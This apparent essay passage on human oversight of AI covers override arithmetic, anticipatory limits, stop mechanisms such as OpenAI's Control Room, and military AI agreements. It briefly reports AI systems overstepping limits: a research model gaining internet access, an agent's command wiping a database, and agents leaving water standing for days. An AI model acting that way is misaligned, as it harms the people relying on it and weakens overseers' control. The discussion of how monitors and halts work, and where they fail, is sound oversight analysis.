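Keeping people in control can lead to more injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The analysis is the company's own, and it can't show how the cars would do on roads or in weather where they have seldom driven. But if the rates hold, a city that required human drivers for the same trips would have more than five times as many injury crashes.

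Microsoft reported a similar gap in medicine in October 2026, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The gap is too large to dismiss, though it may differ in a clinic, because real patients can be frightened or forget symptoms and simulated ones can't.

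Letting a machine decide and a person override it is an obvious compromise, but it can produce more mistakes than leaving the machine alone. Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer corrects half of its 100 mistakes but also overturns 8% of its right decisions, which is 72. The number of right decisions falls from 900 to 878. She raises it only if she overturns fewer than about 5.6% of the system's right decisions. If the system were right 990 times and she still caught half its mistakes, that limit would be about 0.5%.

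Experiments show the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges' bail decisions and found that nearly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

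Overriding can work well when people have information the machine lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline whose software had sometimes displayed wrong risk scores because of a fault. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, because they could compare each score with other information about the case. The utility's engineer could make the same kind of comparison if a station hand phoned to say the water was brown.

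These studies mostly count mistakes, so a wasted test counts as much as a missed cancer. A reviewer who lowers the total from 900 to 878 may be worth keeping if one of her 50 corrections prevents a disaster. But that would require evidence that she catches the disasters, and the experiment with Claude Code's testers is discouraging on that point.

### Deciding well and having the right to decide

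A patient may refuse an operation because it is her body, even if her surgeon understands the risks far better than she does. The doctor's claim to have the last word on the diagnosis rests on being good at diagnosis, so Microsoft's results weaken that claim but not the patient's right to refuse.

Like the doctor, the engineer decides on other people's behalf, so if the agents reliably choose better pump speeds, she can't object that the choice belongs to her. The residents she serves can still insist on deciding what the utility should prioritize, including whether a reserve supply is worth higher bills. A driver has a weaker claim to decide for himself than the patient or the residents do, because his driving also puts pedestrians at risk.

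The city would have reason to keep holding votes even if an AI system could forecast the results with 95% accuracy. Relying on forecasts could save money and include people who never vote, but voters can change their minds during a campaign, reject the question or remove the councillors who wrote it. The city also needs real votes to check the forecasts against. If it stopped holding them, nobody could tell whether the forecasts were still accurate.

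### Setting limits in advance

If a person can't review each action, she can decide beforehand what an agent may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic look at overall patterns could miss a breach of confidence. Under *anticipatory oversight*, she works in three stages:

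1. Before the agent starts, she sets its rules, its priorities and the conditions under which it must stop or ask her.
2. The agent acts within those limits, and hands a case to her when it meets one of the conditions.
3. Afterwards she inspects its records and reasons, and revises the limits for the next run.

Baum and colleagues argue that setting limits on an agent is still oversight, and that it complements intervention during the run. They connect it to meaningful human control because the limits can express broad commitments that no single approval would cover, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. They also argue that whoever sets the limits must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions.

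Limits count as oversight only when a person inspects what happened and can correct it before the damage is permanent, and when the agents can't change the limits themselves. The utility's spring-loaded valve is not oversight by itself. Revising the rules after each run therefore works much better for an agent that might decline the wrong meeting than for a weapon, which might hit the wrong house before anyone can revise them.

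Baum and colleagues address the objection that the method gives people an illusion of control. A manager who has written ten pages of limits may feel safe from dangers those limits don't cover. At the utility, limits on pressure and cost would not have stopped the agents from leaving water standing for four days.

The engineer can reduce this problem by requiring the agents to stop and ask whenever any measured quantity leaves the range it has stayed in for the past ten years. If the utility recorded how long water stood in each reservoir, this rule would catch the new schedule even if nobody had thought about chlorine. It would also cause false alarms. With 200 quantities, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of leaving its range harmlessly, she could expect about 73 a year. She could handle that many, but the rule would also block some useful designs because they are unfamiliar, and it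 can't cover anything the utility doesn't measure.

### The power to stop

Someone must also have the right to stop a system. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access and describes its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

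OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model, and that the computers reject these requests once somebody has marked the job as stopped. Stopping is not immediate because the computers store permissions for a short time. They also reject every request if Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it.

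The 35-second halt begins only when somebody decides to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under rules OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If both steps take the full time allowed, an hour passes before the halt begins, and the halt itself is about 1% of the total time. An hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days, but far too late to stop the command that wiped Lemkin's database. Monitoring tools can now pause some jobs themselves, which removes much of the wait.

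More people can hold the right to stop a system than the right to restart it. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the problem isn't solved in time. The utility could let any station worker stop the agents but require two engineers to restart them. OpenAI's staff and monitors can halt its research jobs, but a regulator who wanted to stop them would have to persuade the company or a court.

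A halt can't undo what has already happened, such as a sent message or a stolen password. It also wouldn't stop a model that somebody had copied to another company's machines, where it would run without Control Room's permission. Refusing all requests after a fault suits research jobs, which lose only some time, but it would not suit a city's pumps.

Dependence on the agents can make stopping them too expensive, even when the off switch works. Suppose stopping them just before a failure would prevent $10 million of damage. While station crews can still run the pumps by hand, a stop costs $100,000, so it is worthwhile if the engineer thinks the chance of failure is above 1%. After the crews have gone, a stop costs $5 million in lost supply, so she should wait until she thinks the chance is above 50%, and by then it may be too late. The utility can keep the cost of a stop down by paying for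 crews it seldom needs and by running without the agents for a day every few months, which would also show whether the backup works.

OpenAI could pause for eleven days partly because it stopped research but kept running the products its customers relied on. Even so, it describes the decision as putting it at a competitive disadvantage. Like the engineer, a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to wait for stronger evidence before it stops.

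### What states have agreed on weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding. He said that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

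The first statement covers every military decision, while the second leaves minor ones to machines and doesn't define "major". Bessent also didn't explain what involvement requires. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. People were involved in that decision, but they had about a minute to make it and little chance of making it well.

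Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military decisions. Outsiders therefore have no text against which to check either country's conduct. Xi called more generally for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

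On 21 November, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most favour a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia are reluctant, and any member can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The agreement does not itself ban any weapons. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

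Experts from these countries produced a report in September that calls for human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses a draft under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and people could deactivate the weapon. But the final report allows people to exercise control indirectly, through measures they take before the weapon is used. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the text sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

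Governments have thus accepted a form of anticipatory oversight for weapons without agreeing on how tight the limits must be. A commander could claim to have exercised control in advance whether sending a drone against one radar station for ten minutes or releasing 500 drones over a city for a week to attack whatever they classify as military. In the first case the commander has decided nearly everything that matters, while in the second the machines make most of the decisions about who dies.
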